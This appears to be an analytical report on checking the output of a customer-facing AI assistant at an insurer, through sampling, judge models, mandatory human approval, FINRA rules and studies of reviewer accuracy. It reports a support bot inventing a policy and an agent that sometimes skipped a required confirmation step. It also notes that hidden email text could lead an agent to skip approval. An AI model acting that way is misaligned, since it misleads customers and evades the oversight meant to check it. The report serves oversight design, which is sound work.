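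A series of lots provides more evidence than any single lot. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the international standard known as ISO 2859-1, uses this evidence in its switching rules. Inspection starts at a normal level, becomes tighter when quality deteriorates and may become lighter when quality stays good. The final draft, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), indexes its plans by an acceptance quality limit, which it defines as the worst tolerable quality level, not a desirable one. The draft's scope includes records and administrative procedures, so applying it to office work is reasonable.

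According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, a summary on a commercial website, inspectors switch to tightened inspection when two lots fail within a run of five or fewer. They return to normal inspection after five consecutive passes. If five lots fail under tightened inspection, they stop accepting lots by sample. For the insurer, tightening might mean lowering the acceptance number from 6 to 4. With perfect reviewers, a day with a 4 per cent error rate would then pass 23 per cent of the time instead of 54, but an ordinary day with a 2 per cent error rate would fail more than one time in five.

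The rules work well only if reviewers catch errors reliably. If the error rate doubles to 4 per cent and stays there, perfect reviewers would have a 76 per cent chance of triggering the switch within five days. That chance falls to 7 per cent if reviewers catch only 60 per cent of errors (a sensitivity of 0.6).

### How long a new fault goes unnoticed

A fault that looks unlike the usual errors is easier to catch because reviewers need to spot it only once. Suppose a faulty change puts a recognisable new error into 1 per cent of class A look-ups, producing 80 wrong answers a day. The chance that a given sampled item reveals the fault is 0.01 × 0.6. The chance that at least one of the day's 160 sampled items does is 1 − 0.994¹⁶⁰, or about 62 per cent, rising to 85 per cent by the second day and 94 per cent by the third. On average, the insurer finds the fault in 1.6 days, after about 130 wrong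 answers.

A rarer fault takes longer to find but does less harm each day, and the two effects nearly cancel. If the sample covers a share *f* of outputs, each wrong answer has a chance of *f × s* of being the one that gives the fault away. The expected number of wrong answers up to that point is therefore

*1 / (f × s)*

With a 2 per cent sample and a sensitivity of 0.6, a new fault causes about 83 errors on average before reviewers catch one, however common the fault is. The figure of 130 above is higher because reviewers read the sample in daily batches. Multiplying 83 by the harm per error gives a quick estimate of what the fault will cost before anyone notices it. At this sampling rate, that is about $420 in class A and about $33,000 in class B.

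The 2026 edition of ISO's standard extends skip-lot inspection, in which inspectors leave whole lots unchecked after a run of good results. In the final draft, a process can qualify after good results from ten consecutive lots, and inspectors then check two lots in five, chosen at random. If the insurer skipped days in the same way, the average delay in the example would rise from 1.6 days to about four, and the number of wrong answers would rise to more than 320. That may be tolerable for look-ups, but skipping days would save only $192 a day.

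The fault takes much longer to detect if the new errors look like the old ones. Reviewers already find about two errors a day, and the fault raises that to about three. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the rise, at the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the insurer would need about 2,350 readings, which would take 15 days. By then the fault would have produced 1,200 wrong answers. Reviewers should therefore record each error's type and source document, because three errors in a day are not unusual unless they all come from the same clause, which would point to a fault.

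### When a sample is enough

The case for sampling alone, with no review before release, has four premises:

1. A single error is bearable, or somebody can correct it in time.
2. The assistant behaves much the same between one sample and the next.
3. Reviewers recognise errors when they read them.
4. A bad result leads to action.

If all four premises hold, errors that review misses do little harm and a new fault doesn't last long. The reasoning seems valid, so the doubts are about whether the premises are true.

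Some errors in class A are unacceptable, such as a wrong answer to the daily question about a smell of gas. At an error rate of 2 per cent, one wrong answer goes out every 50 days on average. A 2 per cent sample would catch roughly one in 83 of them, or one about every 11 years. Any practical increase in the sample would make little difference, so the insurer still needs the fixed rule that removes such questions from the class. Sampling can then be enough for the remaining look-ups.

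Errors that cluster in one topic cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the old clause on empty homes makes eight look-ups a day wrong. These add only 0.1 percentage points to class A's error rate, and the daily sample has about a 9 per cent chance of revealing the fault. If the insurer treated the 24 daily look-ups on empty homes as a separate stratum and read five of them, the chance would rise to about two-thirds.

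This requires somebody to think of the right stratum in advance, and the assistant's records can help. Badagi and colleagues want an organisation to be able to retrieve, for any output, the model version, instructions and passages used to produce it. The insurer could then stratify by source document and read the first few answers that draw on each newly published document.

The premise of stability is the weakest for an AI assistant. ISO intends its standard for a continuing series of lots from one producer and one production process, with separate processes inspected separately. An update to the underlying model arguably creates a new process. The insurer needs seven days to reach 998 clean items. If an update arrives on the fifth day, the items from before it came from a different version of the assistant, so the count should start again. The insurer wouldn't know to restart the count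 if the update was unannounced.

Badagi and colleagues recommend running a fixed set of test questions at least daily, and again after any change to the model or its instructions. They also recommend investigating any instruction whose score falls by more than 5 per cent in seven days. Because the questions stay the same, a change in the mix of customers can't hide a change in the assistant. But the set covers only questions that somebody thought to include, so it complements the random sample. When the insurer knows of an update, it can also tighten inspection that day instead of waiting for two lots to fail.

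A single sensitivity figure hides differences in how well reviewers recognise each kind of error. An average of 0.6 might mean that they catch nearly all wrong sums and almost no outdated clauses. For a kind of error they never recognise, *s* is zero, and no sample is large enough to reveal it. A reviewer who compares an answer only with the passage that the assistant retrieved will approve last year's 60 days every time, so she also needs the current policy wording.

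The last premise is that management acts quickly on what the sample finds. If the insurer finds the new fault after 1.6 days but takes five more to fix it, another 400 wrong answers go out, three times as many as before the discovery. Doubling the sample would prevent about 35 wrong answers and cost another $320 a day, while fixing the fault one day sooner would prevent 80. It helps to decide in advance which result triggers a rollback, which one moves the class to mandatory review, and who has the authority to order either.

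### Scoring every output automatically

Software can score all 10,000 outputs a day. The scorer is often a second language model, called a judge, which reads each answer and labels it correct or incorrect. Singh offers scoring every output as the alternative to auditing 1 to 3 per cent of interactions, but its value depends on how accurate the labels are.

Suppose a judge flags 80 per cent of wrong look-ups and, by mistake, 5 per cent of correct ones. In class A it will flag 128 wrong answers and 392 correct ones each day. A manager who took every flag for an error would put the error rate at 6.5 per cent instead of 2. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that such raw scores are generally biased, and uses a calibration set, which both people and the judge have labelled, to measure how often the judge is right. The standard correction is

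*p = (o − a) / (d − a)*

where *o* is the share of all answers flagged, *a* the share of correct answers flagged and *d* the share of wrong answers flagged. With these figures it gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2 per cent.

When errors are rare, the corrected estimate is sensitive to small changes in *a*. The insurer would estimate an error rate of 3.3 per cent if it believed that *a* was 4 per cent, but only 0.7 per cent if it believed that *a* was 6 per cent. The correction's denominator measures how well the judge tells wrong answers from right ones, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates become unstable when the denominator is small.

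Calibrating the judge takes human readings that could instead measure the assistant directly. If perfect reviewers do 1,600 random readings to calibrate the judge, the corrected error rate has a margin of about 1.5 points. Using the same readings to measure the assistant directly gives a margin of 0.7 points. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* treats the two as competing uses of one budget, and the better choice depends on how well the judge tells good responses from bad ones and what each kind of review costs.

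The insurer can also estimate the rate from the human readings and use the judge's labels to reduce the noise. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that even a modestly predictive judge reduces the number of human reviews needed. The reduction depends on *R²*, the share of the variation in human labels that the judge's labels predict. For the judge in this example, *R²* is about 0.18, which would cut the readings needed for a half-point margin from 3,012 to roughly 2,470. An insurer that overestimated *R²* from a pilot study would do too few human readings.

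A judge is more useful for detecting a sudden rise in errors. It normally flags about 520 look-ups a day, give or take 22. If it detects the new fault as well as it does other errors, the 80 extra wrong answers will raise the count to about 580, a clear jump on the first day. People reviewing a sample would need 15 days to notice the same fault if its errors looked like ordinary ones.

A judge may miss the fault that matters. One common automated measure, which Badagi and colleagues call faithfulness, is whether the retrieved passages support each claim in an answer. An answer that accurately repeats a retrieved clause from last year gets full marks, even if the clause has since changed.

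For this reason, the human sample has to include answers that the judge passed. In the example, 32 of the nearly 7,500 answers the judge passes each day are wrong, so a reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.6 would read about 390 passed answers for each error she found. Reading only the flagged answers would be less dull, but it would show how often the judge raises false alarms and not which errors it misses.

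Reviewers should also label answers without seeing the judge's verdict. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes an audit of automatic grading that followed part of this advice. The audit covered 150 responses, stratified partly by the automatic label, and the form hid that label from the annotator. However, ChatGPT proposed a label for each response and a single annotator reviewed the proposals, so the human check relied on another model. The paper discloses this and doesn't claim that the audit estimates accuracy over the whole test set.

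Calibration also relies on the human labels being correct. If reviewers miss 40 per cent of errors, they will record about 51 of the judge's 128 correct flags each day as false alarms, and the judge will look worse than it is. A calibration can become outdated when the model changes, because a judge that recognised the old model's mistakes may not recognise the new one's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* advises against sharing one calibration between models without a specific justification. After a model update, the insurer therefore needs fresh human labels before it can use the judge to measure whether the assistant has improved or got worse.

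## Mandatory review before a message leaves the organisation

If the insurer relied on a 2 per cent sample in class B, a new fault would cause about $33,000 of harm before a reviewer caught it. Many organisations find that unacceptable and follow a simpler rule that a person must approve every message to an outsider.

The argument for reviewing external messages before they are sent is that recipients rely on what the organisation tells them and, unlike its staff, usually can't check it. A wrong message can also bind the organisation or make it liable, and once the recipient has acted on it, a correction often comes too late. These problems seem much smaller for messages between colleagues, so reviewers should spend their time on external ones. The argument depends on reviewers catching enough errors to justify the delay, an assumption that usually goes unstated.

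### Liability for an assistant's reply

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held the airline responsible for what its website chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but according to a page linked from the same answer, the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and the tribunal ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

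The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Since the liability was for a careless statement, the case is better evidence that a reply can expose an organisation to liability than that it can bind one by contract. A small-claims decision also doesn't bind other courts. But the loss was about the size assumed for a class B error, and a reviewer with the airline's own page open would probably have noticed the mistake.

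In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI code editor, wrote to its support address because they kept getting logged out when they switched computers. An AI support bot replied that a subscription covered only one device. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised publicly and explained that the company had no such policy, but by then users had posted the reply online and some had announced that they were cancelling. A reply to one customer can therefore reach many other people. Review would have been easy, since an email can wait an hour and any employee who knew the product could have spotted the invented rule.

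### A live chat, a standard answer and an internal note

Moffatt asked the question in a chat window, where the reasons for review still apply but making the customer wait for it works badly. Each class B review prevents $4.80 of harm on average and costs $2, so it is worth doing only if the wait costs the average customer less than $2.80. A delayed letter about next year's premium easily meets that condition, but a delayed reply to someone standing in a flooded kitchen probably does not. The insurer could let the assistant answer at once from approved text and pass everything else to a person, or it could tell the customer when to expect a checked reply.

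Replies that copy approved text may not be worth reviewing. If a reply repeats, word for word, a paragraph that a person has already approved, a second reviewer can catch only a mismatch between the paragraph and the question. Suppose half of the class B replies, 990 a day, are exact copies and 0.5 per cent of them have this fault. Reviewing a copy would prevent $1.20 of harm on average and cost $2. The other 990 replies would have an error rate of 3.5 per cent, and reviewing only those would yield a net gain of $6,336 a day, compared with $5,544 for reviewing the whole class. The program that recognises exact copies must compare them with the current version of the approved text, because outdated text, such as last year's clause on empty homes, was also approved.

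An internal message can do as much harm as an external one. Suppose the assistant summarises a claims file for a manager, confuses two customers with the same name, and wrongly reports that one of them once made a fraudulent claim. The manager then refuses that customer's new claim. If the harm is $5,000, a $2 review of such a summary prevents $60 of harm on average. Reviewing the refusal letter may not catch the error, because a reviewer who checks the letter against the summary will find that they match.

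Whether a message leaves the organisation is therefore a rough indicator of the harm it could do, but software can detect external messages with near certainty. A mail server can hold every message with an outside address, whereas a risk score is an estimate. It seems sensible to review external messages by default, but exempt exact copies of current approved text and add internal outputs that somebody will use to make a decision about a person.

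### The American rule for brokers

US securities firms have long worked under this kind of rule. FINRA, the industry body that regulates them, divides written messages by audience in *2210. Communications with the Public*. A *retail communication* goes to more than 25 retail investors within any 30 days, *correspondence* goes to 25 or fewer, and an *institutional communication* goes only to institutional investors, such as large pension plans.

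A qualified registered principal must approve each retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. Correspondence falls under FINRA's general supervision rule, Rule 3110, which allows a firm to base the amount of review on risk and to review only a sample. The same applies to retail communications in interactive online forums and to those that neither make a recommendation nor promote the firm's products or services.

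Applied to the insurer, this scheme would require approval of the class C notices and allow sampling of the class B replies. In the earlier formula for harm, this means the level of review depends mostly on *n*, the number of recipients, and little on *v*, the loss to each. A letter advising one retired customer to move all her savings into a single fund counts as correspondence, even if the advice could ruin her. Rule 2210 therefore doesn't require the firm to approve the letter in advance, though the firm may choose to.

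The scheme deals more carefully with reused and forwarded text. A firm's own principal doesn't have to approve a retail communication if another firm has filed it, FINRA has found it apparently consistent with its standards, and the text has not materially changed. A firm also doesn't have to refile a template when it only updates the statistics. But a firm can't treat a message as institutional if it has reason to believe that any excerpt will reach retail investors. The same problem arises when the insurer's clerk pastes look-ups into emails. FINRA also defines "internal" narrowly. It counts training material for another broker's representatives as an institutional communication, even if the two brokers are affiliated.

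The limit of 25 is hard to apply to AI assistants. An assistant may give nearly the same paragraph to 26 customers in a month, one at a time. Each message looks like correspondence, but together they might count as a retail communication that nobody decided to send. FINRA (2026) notes in Regulatory Notice 26-14 that chatbot messages can fall into any of the three categories, depending on their nature.

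### The 2026 proposal

In that notice, published on 9 July 2026, FINRA proposes to drop the general requirement that a principal approve retail communications before use. Each firm would instead write procedures that determine which categories need prior approval. The procedures would have to be "reasonably designed" to ensure that communications meet FINRA's content standards, which would stay the same for the matters discussed here. A firm that did not review everything in advance would have to train its staff, document the training, carry out surveillance and follow-up, and keep evidence that it had followed its procedures. Research reports for retail investors would still need prior approval, and a firm could continue to approve everything in advance.

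The notice lists eight factors for firms to consider, and firms may add others. The right-hand column below very roughly matches the eight listed factors to the terms of the insurer's calculation.

| Factor in the proposal | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|
| Nature and complexity of the product, and the firm's familiarity with it | Error rate and loss |
| Qualifications and experience of whoever prepared or endorsed the content | Error rate |
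| Whether it makes a recommendation or promotes the firm's product or service | Loss and reliance |
| Whether it promotes something offered through an affiliate or third party | Error rate |
| Whether it appears tailored to an audience or individual | Reliance |
| Performance data, rankings or comparisons | Error rate and loss |
| Medium and method of distribution | Number of recipients and chance of correction |
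| History of problems with the product, service or method | Error rate |

Under the current rule, the number of recipients almost entirely determines whether a message needs approval. Under the notice, it counts only as part of the medium and method of distribution. The notice does not assign weights to the factors or set a score at which approval becomes necessary.

Several of FINRA's reasons for the change concern AI. The standard that applies to an AI-generated message depends on how widely the firm distributes it and whether it recommends or promotes anything. This can be hard to determine, especially when AI can produce messages quickly and in large numbers. Some commenters had also told FINRA that a fixed requirement for a principal's approval fits badly with extensive use of AI to supervise, review or approve messages. FINRA accepts that firms can use AI tools in supervision if they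 vet, test and monitor the tools, and it holds firms responsible for their messages whether a person or a machine wrote them.

The argument from volume is weaker than it looks, because a firm that sends ten times as many messages at the same error rate also sends ten times as many errors. The rule *p × s × h > c* contains no term for volume, so if review is worthwhile for one message, it is worthwhile for a hundred thousand similar ones. Volume matters when it makes qualified reviewers scarce, which raises *c*, or makes them hurry, which lowers *s*. Either problem could justify better tools or more staff as easily as fewer reviews. FINRA also argues that retail communications differ greatly in risk and that the riskiest should get the strictest review. This argument is much stronger, and would hold even if the number of messages never grew.

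FINRA concedes that the change may reduce oversight of some communications but expects no "material loss of investor protections". The notice contains no estimate of how many errors principals now stop before release, which would be the most useful figure for judging that expectation.

### Support and objections

Arroyave, a consultant who spent several years running a broker's compliance technology, supports the proposal but points out in a comment letter that it doesn't define "reasonably designed". Firms acting in good faith could build very different systems and learn only during an enforcement audit which one FINRA prefers. Arroyave asks for worked examples.

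The missing definition matters for sampling because the proposal requires surveillance without specifying how large a sample should be or what it should be able to detect. A firm could fill the gap by stating the error rate it wants to rule out and the share of errors its reviewers catch. An examiner could then dispute those figures, which would be more useful than arguing over whether a 2 per cent sample sounds large enough.

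Arroyave also objects that the notice mostly covers AI as a writer of messages and barely covers AI as a reviewer. A tool that approves messages becomes part of the firm's own controls, so Arroyave wants records of which model version assessed which message, monitoring of false positives and negatives, and a named person who is accountable. Arroyave would send ambiguous or slang-heavy language to a qualified human by default, arguing that current AI can't interpret it reliably. The letter includes no test results for that claim, but a firm could test it fairly easily by running the tool on a few hundred messages that experts have already labelled.

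The firm has to capture a message before it can sample it or queue it for review, and brokers depend on outside vendors to archive each new platform. The insurer would also fail to capture a message if an employee copied the draft into a private messaging app.

The International Council for Derivative Trading supports replacing mandatory approval with a risk-based standard, and comments on only one factor in it, the preparer's qualifications. The council issues credentials and discloses that it could benefit from a rule that gives them weight. The qualifications factor is hard to apply when AI drafts the message, because a language model has no licence or work history. FINRA notes that for such messages a firm may consider the qualifications of the people who supervise, validate or review the AI tool.

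By contrast, a coalition of state regulators urged FINRA to monitor more closely how brokers use social media and AI to communicate with the public, according to Corso (2026) in *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications*.

Comments closed on 11 September 2026, and FINRA appears to have taken no formal step on the proposal since. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved a separate amendment to Rule 2210 on 15 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns*. The amendment allows brokers to communicate projected returns under certain conditions and keeps the requirement for a principal's approval.

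### Errors that survived approval

The notice also contains rare figures on messages that had already passed a human check. Firms must file some kinds of retail communication with FINRA, whose staff review each one and report whether it meets the standards. The figures below cover the required filings from 2023 to 2025.

| Filings | Number | Noncompliant |
|---|---|---|
| Filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |
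| Filed before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| – of these, new firms' first-year filings | 1,295 | 69% |
| – of these, fund rankings or comparisons of the firm's own making | 1,315 | 13% |

FINRA requires a principal to approve every item before it is filed, without the exceptions that apply to other messages, and each filing must give the principal's name and the date of approval. If the firms followed these rules, the percentages imply that principals approved about 18,400 items that FINRA's staff then found noncompliant. "Noncompliant" covers technical faults as well as misleading claims, but the figure still shows that many faults get past qualified reviewers who must put their names to the approval.

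It would be wrong to conclude that principals catch 90 per cent of errors, because the data leave out everything that principals corrected or refused before filing. If a share *p* of drafts is faulty and the principal corrects a share *s* of those, the share still faulty on filing is

*q = p × (1 − s)*

and so *s = 1 − q / p*. FINRA's figures give *q*, about 10 per cent for the larger group, but not *p*. If 11 per cent of the drafts were faulty, principals caught only 9 per cent of the faults. If 25 per cent were faulty, they caught 60 per cent, and if half were, they caught 80 per cent. All three are compatible with the same filings.

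Some of the noncompliant items may not be oversights, because a principal can read a sentence carefully and judge it fair and balanced while FINRA's staff disagree. The staff presumably miss some faults too. To measure sensitivity, a firm would have to keep the original drafts, or seed the queue with known errors and count how many its reviewers find. Researchers have done something like this with clinicians who check drafted replies to patients.

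Most of the gap between the noncompliance rates for advance filings (24 per cent) and items filed after use (10 per cent) comes from which firms had to file in advance. New firms must do so for widely distributed communications during their first year, and 889 of their 1,295 filings were noncompliant. Without those filings, the advance rate falls to about 6 per cent, below the rate for items filed after use. The two groups also cover different products, since about 150,000 of the filings in the data are ordinary fund communications, which firms generally file after use. Firms averaged 299 filings each, but the median was eight, so a few large firms supply most of the data.

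The timing of review also affects whether investors see a faulty item. Firms must withhold fund rankings they create themselves until they have made any changes FINRA specifies, so FINRA can catch a fault before investors see it. When an item is filed after use, investors may see a misleading advertisement for five weeks, because the firm can wait up to ten business days to file it and FINRA staff took 15 business days on average to review one in 2025.

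These differences undermine one of FINRA's own comparisons. FINRA proposes that firms file those fund rankings after use instead of before, partly because their noncompliance rate is 13 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for all advance filings. Because new firms raise the 24 per cent figure, a fairer comparison is with ordinary fund communications, whose filing schedule the rankings would join. Their noncompliance rate is 9.6 per cent, lower than that of the rankings. The change may still be reasonable, since FINRA receives only about 440 rankings filings a year.

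### Asking before an assistant sends an email

Principals review messages that colleagues bring to them. An assistant that can send email has to stop and ask for review before sending, and developers have built that pause in two ways.

In one design, the model itself determines which actions need approval. According to the Operator system card (January 2025), OpenAI trained this web-browsing agent to request the user's confirmation before consequential steps such as sending an email. In OpenAI's tests, it did so in 92 per cent of the cases where it should have. At that rate, about 158 of the insurer's 1,980 daily class B replies would go out unreviewed. Newer models may well do better, but a model that has misread its task may also misjudge whether the task needs approval, and text hidden in an incoming email might cause it to skip the request. OpenAI added a second safeguard for sensitive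 sites such as email, where the agent paused if the user stopped watching.

In the other design, ordinary program code enforces the pause. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a developer list the actions that must wait for a person. When the model tries to send an email, the program holds the email and saves the state of the work. The person can then approve the email, edit it (to change the recipient, for example) or reject it with an explanation. This design is clearly better for mandatory review because the program won't send anything without a decision, so the model can't skip the step.

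Neither design trains the user who confirms the draft to review it, so the insurer still has to train her or send the draft to someone who can check it.

### Building the approval step

The program that holds class B replies needs to give reviewers enough information to find a mistake. It should show the customer's whole question and the reply exactly as the customer will receive it, including recipients, attachments and links. Next to the reply, it should show the retrieved passages with their dates and provide a way to search the current policy wording.

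Rejecting a draft should take no more effort than approving it. If approval takes one click and rejection takes a form with six fields, a reviewer with forty drafts waiting will approve the doubtful ones. Reviewers also need to be able to pass a draft to a specialist. Managers shouldn't set a target for approvals per hour, since that rewards reviewers for not finding problems. Rejection must also prevent the draft from being sent by other means. If a colleague can paste it into an ordinary email and send it, the review is only advisory.

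An approval should apply to one version of one message. When the reviewer approves, the program can calculate a *hash*, a short code that changes if even one character of the message changes. The hash should cover the recipients and attachments as well as the text. Just before sending, the program calculates the hash again and blocks the message if the two differ. Otherwise, a later formatting or translation step could alter the approved text without anyone noticing.

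FINRA's exemption for reused content depends on whether a change is "material", and deciding that takes judgement. A program should be stricter and send any altered text back to the reviewer. Standard letters are a reasonable exception. A person can approve the fixed wording once, along with the permitted range for each blank, and the program can then check that a date field contains a date and that an excess is one the company offers. It can't check that the excess is right for a particular customer unless it reads that customer's policy record. For notices to thousands of people, the approved package should include the mailing list, and there is a good case for a second approver.

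An approval should expire when any document behind the reply changes or when the customer writes again. Suppose a reviewer approves the reply about the burst pipe at five on Friday, and the program will send it at ten on Monday. At nine on Monday the insurer publishes a new clause on empty homes. The text of the reply has not changed, so the hash still matches, but the reply is now wrong. A new message from the customer could also change the answer, for example if she adds that a neighbour checked the house every week. A time limit, perhaps one working day, covers changes that the program doesn't detect. Each approval should also allow the program to send the reply only once, so that a software fault can't send a duplicate.

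The records can follow FINRA's requirements for retail communications fairly closely: a copy of the message, the dates of its first and last use, the principal who approved it and the date of approval. The insurer should also keep the original draft and the reviewer's changes, which FINRA's data lack. These would show how often reviewers make corrections.

Suppose a class B review takes three minutes, which costs $2 at $40 an hour. The 1,980 daily replies then take 99 hours to review. Fifteen reviewers who each spend seven hours a day on the queue can review 2,100 replies, only 120 more than arrive. If a storm doubles the number of questions for one day, 1,860 replies will still be waiting that evening. At 120 a day, the backlog will take more than 15 working days to clear.

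The insurer must decide in advance what happens when no reviewer responds in time. The default should be to hold the reply. Software often lets a request go ahead after a set time without a response, but doing so for a mandatory review would be a serious mistake, because it would remove the check on the days when errors are likely to do the most harm.

Holding everything for three weeks would be intolerable too, and managers will be tempted to tell reviewers to work faster. If reviewers halve the time per review and sensitivity falls from 0.6 to 0.3, they clear all 3,960 replies that day, but about 55 of the 79 errors reach customers. The insurer could instead use the risk score from the breast screening comparison, which picked out a fifth of the replies that together contained 81 per cent of the errors. Reviewers would check those 800 replies at the normal pace, then as many of the others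 as time allowed. If the insurer released the remaining 1,860 low-scoring replies unread, about 37 errors in total would reach customers.

Under these assumptions, reviewing part of the queue carefully is better than rushing through all of it, but releasing the other replies unread suspends mandatory review for them. This is a policy change, so the insurer should approve the conditions for it before the storm, rather than while 1,860 customers are waiting. Until someone suspends review under those conditions, the assistant can send each customer an approved message with the emergency number and an honest estimate of the wait.

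## How many errors human reviewers catch

The insurer's figures so far are based on a reviewer finding and correcting 60 per cent of errors. Reviewing every class B reply is clearly worth the money at that rate, but not at 20 per cent. Researchers have measured rates from under 15 per cent to over 90 per cent, which seem to depend heavily on how rare the errors are and what the reviewer can check against.

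### What an approval rate leaves open

A *false alarm* is a correct item that a reviewer rejects or needlessly changes, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct items that become false alarms. The ordinary records of a review queue show how many drafts reviewers approved, so managers tend to look at that. The records don't show the false alarm rate or the reviewers' sensitivity.

The approval rate is a very poor measure of how many errors reviewers catch. If class B's reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors and never raise a false alarm, they approve 98.8 per cent of drafts. The rate would be 98 per cent if the reviewers were perfect and 100 per cent if they never read the drafts. Reviewers who rejected 24 drafts a day at random would also approve 98.8 per cent, but would stop only about one wrong reply every two days.

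Sensitivity can also mislead if nobody measures false alarms. A reviewer who rejects four in five drafts at random will stop 80 per cent of the errors, but also 80 per cent of the good drafts. Reviewers show skill only if they reject wrong drafts more often than right ones.

### Twenty physicians and four wrong drafts

Biro and colleagues measured sensitivity directly in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington 18 patient messages each, with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" them to fictitious patients. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, they missed 66.6 per cent of the erroneous drafts on average, so their sensitivity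 was about one-third.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians did not adequately address it, and only one physician corrected all four.

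Seven to nine of the physicians (35 to 45 per cent) sent a given erroneous draft unedited. At least four others edited each draft but left the error in, so editing a draft did not show that a physician had read it carefully. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75 per cent thought them safe to use.

The outdated vaccine advice is the closest match to the insurer's old clause on empty homes, since both are fluent statements of something that used to be true. But the one-third figure is not a reliable estimate for an insurance office. Its margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way even if the 80 decisions had been independent, which they weren't, because everyone saw the same four errors. Four other errors might have been much easier or harder to spot. The physicians also knew that no real patient would read the replies. And 22 per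 cent of the drafts were wrong, compared with 2 per cent in class B, so the physicians had far more errors to find than the insurer's reviewers would.

### Drafted replies in live use

In working clinics, staff do not use most of the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the audit logs of 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York City from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4 per cent of the drafts. Better prompts had raised the share from 12 to 20 per cent. Replies went out 6.76 per cent faster, but the software also drafted replies to the 80 per cent of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff needless text to look at.

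Other clinics had similar results. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reported that clinicians at Stanford used 20 per cent of drafts and saved no time, though they felt less burdened. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) found that physicians in San Diego spent longer reading messages, took as long as before to reply, and wrote longer replies.

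A clinician who discards four drafts in five is not approving them automatically, which counts somewhat against a pessimistic reading of Biro and colleagues. In live systems, clinicians can also ignore the draft and write their own reply, which is a safeguard. But they may discard a draft because it is too long or too effusive, and audit logs don't show whether the drafts they kept were correct. In one of the 23 studies covered by Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, about 7 per cent of drafts written for hypothetical cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. We would need to know how many such drafts clinicians keep to judge how well their review works.

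These drafts came from 2023 and 2024 models. Newer models presumably write better, but their drafts may still miss details about the patient. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes how Dartmouth researchers compared AI drafts with physicians' real replies, using 146,000 conversations from a rural health system. The AI drafts often missed clinical context and could increase the amount of editing, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

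### Where review worked well

Some much better results come from dictation. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that doctors at two American health organisations had dictated in 2016, years before language models drafted such notes. A professional transcriptionist edited each machine-transcribed note, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The share of notes with at least one clinically significant error fell from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking, attributes this drop to human review.

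| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors | Net reduction at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition alone | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 91% |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 49% |

Most of the improvement came from the transcriptionists, whose job is to correct text against a recording. The physicians removed about half of the remaining errors. Those errors were probably harder to find, and the physicians typically signed about a day after getting the text back, when their memory of the dictation would have faded.

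Speech recognition also makes errors that are easy to notice. In one note, the software transcribed "follow up in 3 to 5 days" as "neck veins are evaluated". Language models rarely make errors this odd, so the 91 per cent is better evidence for checking against a source than for checking AI drafts in general.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* offers more direct support for reviewing AI drafts. In a randomised trial, general cardiologists worked with a language model and reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5 per cent of its responses. They usually identified the hallucinations, and their assisted assessments had fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. Specialists who study one case closely are also better placed to catch errors than a clerk with 130 replies to review.

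### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers who see a machine's answer first tend to shift their own judgement towards it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on this automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent when the suggestion was wrong.

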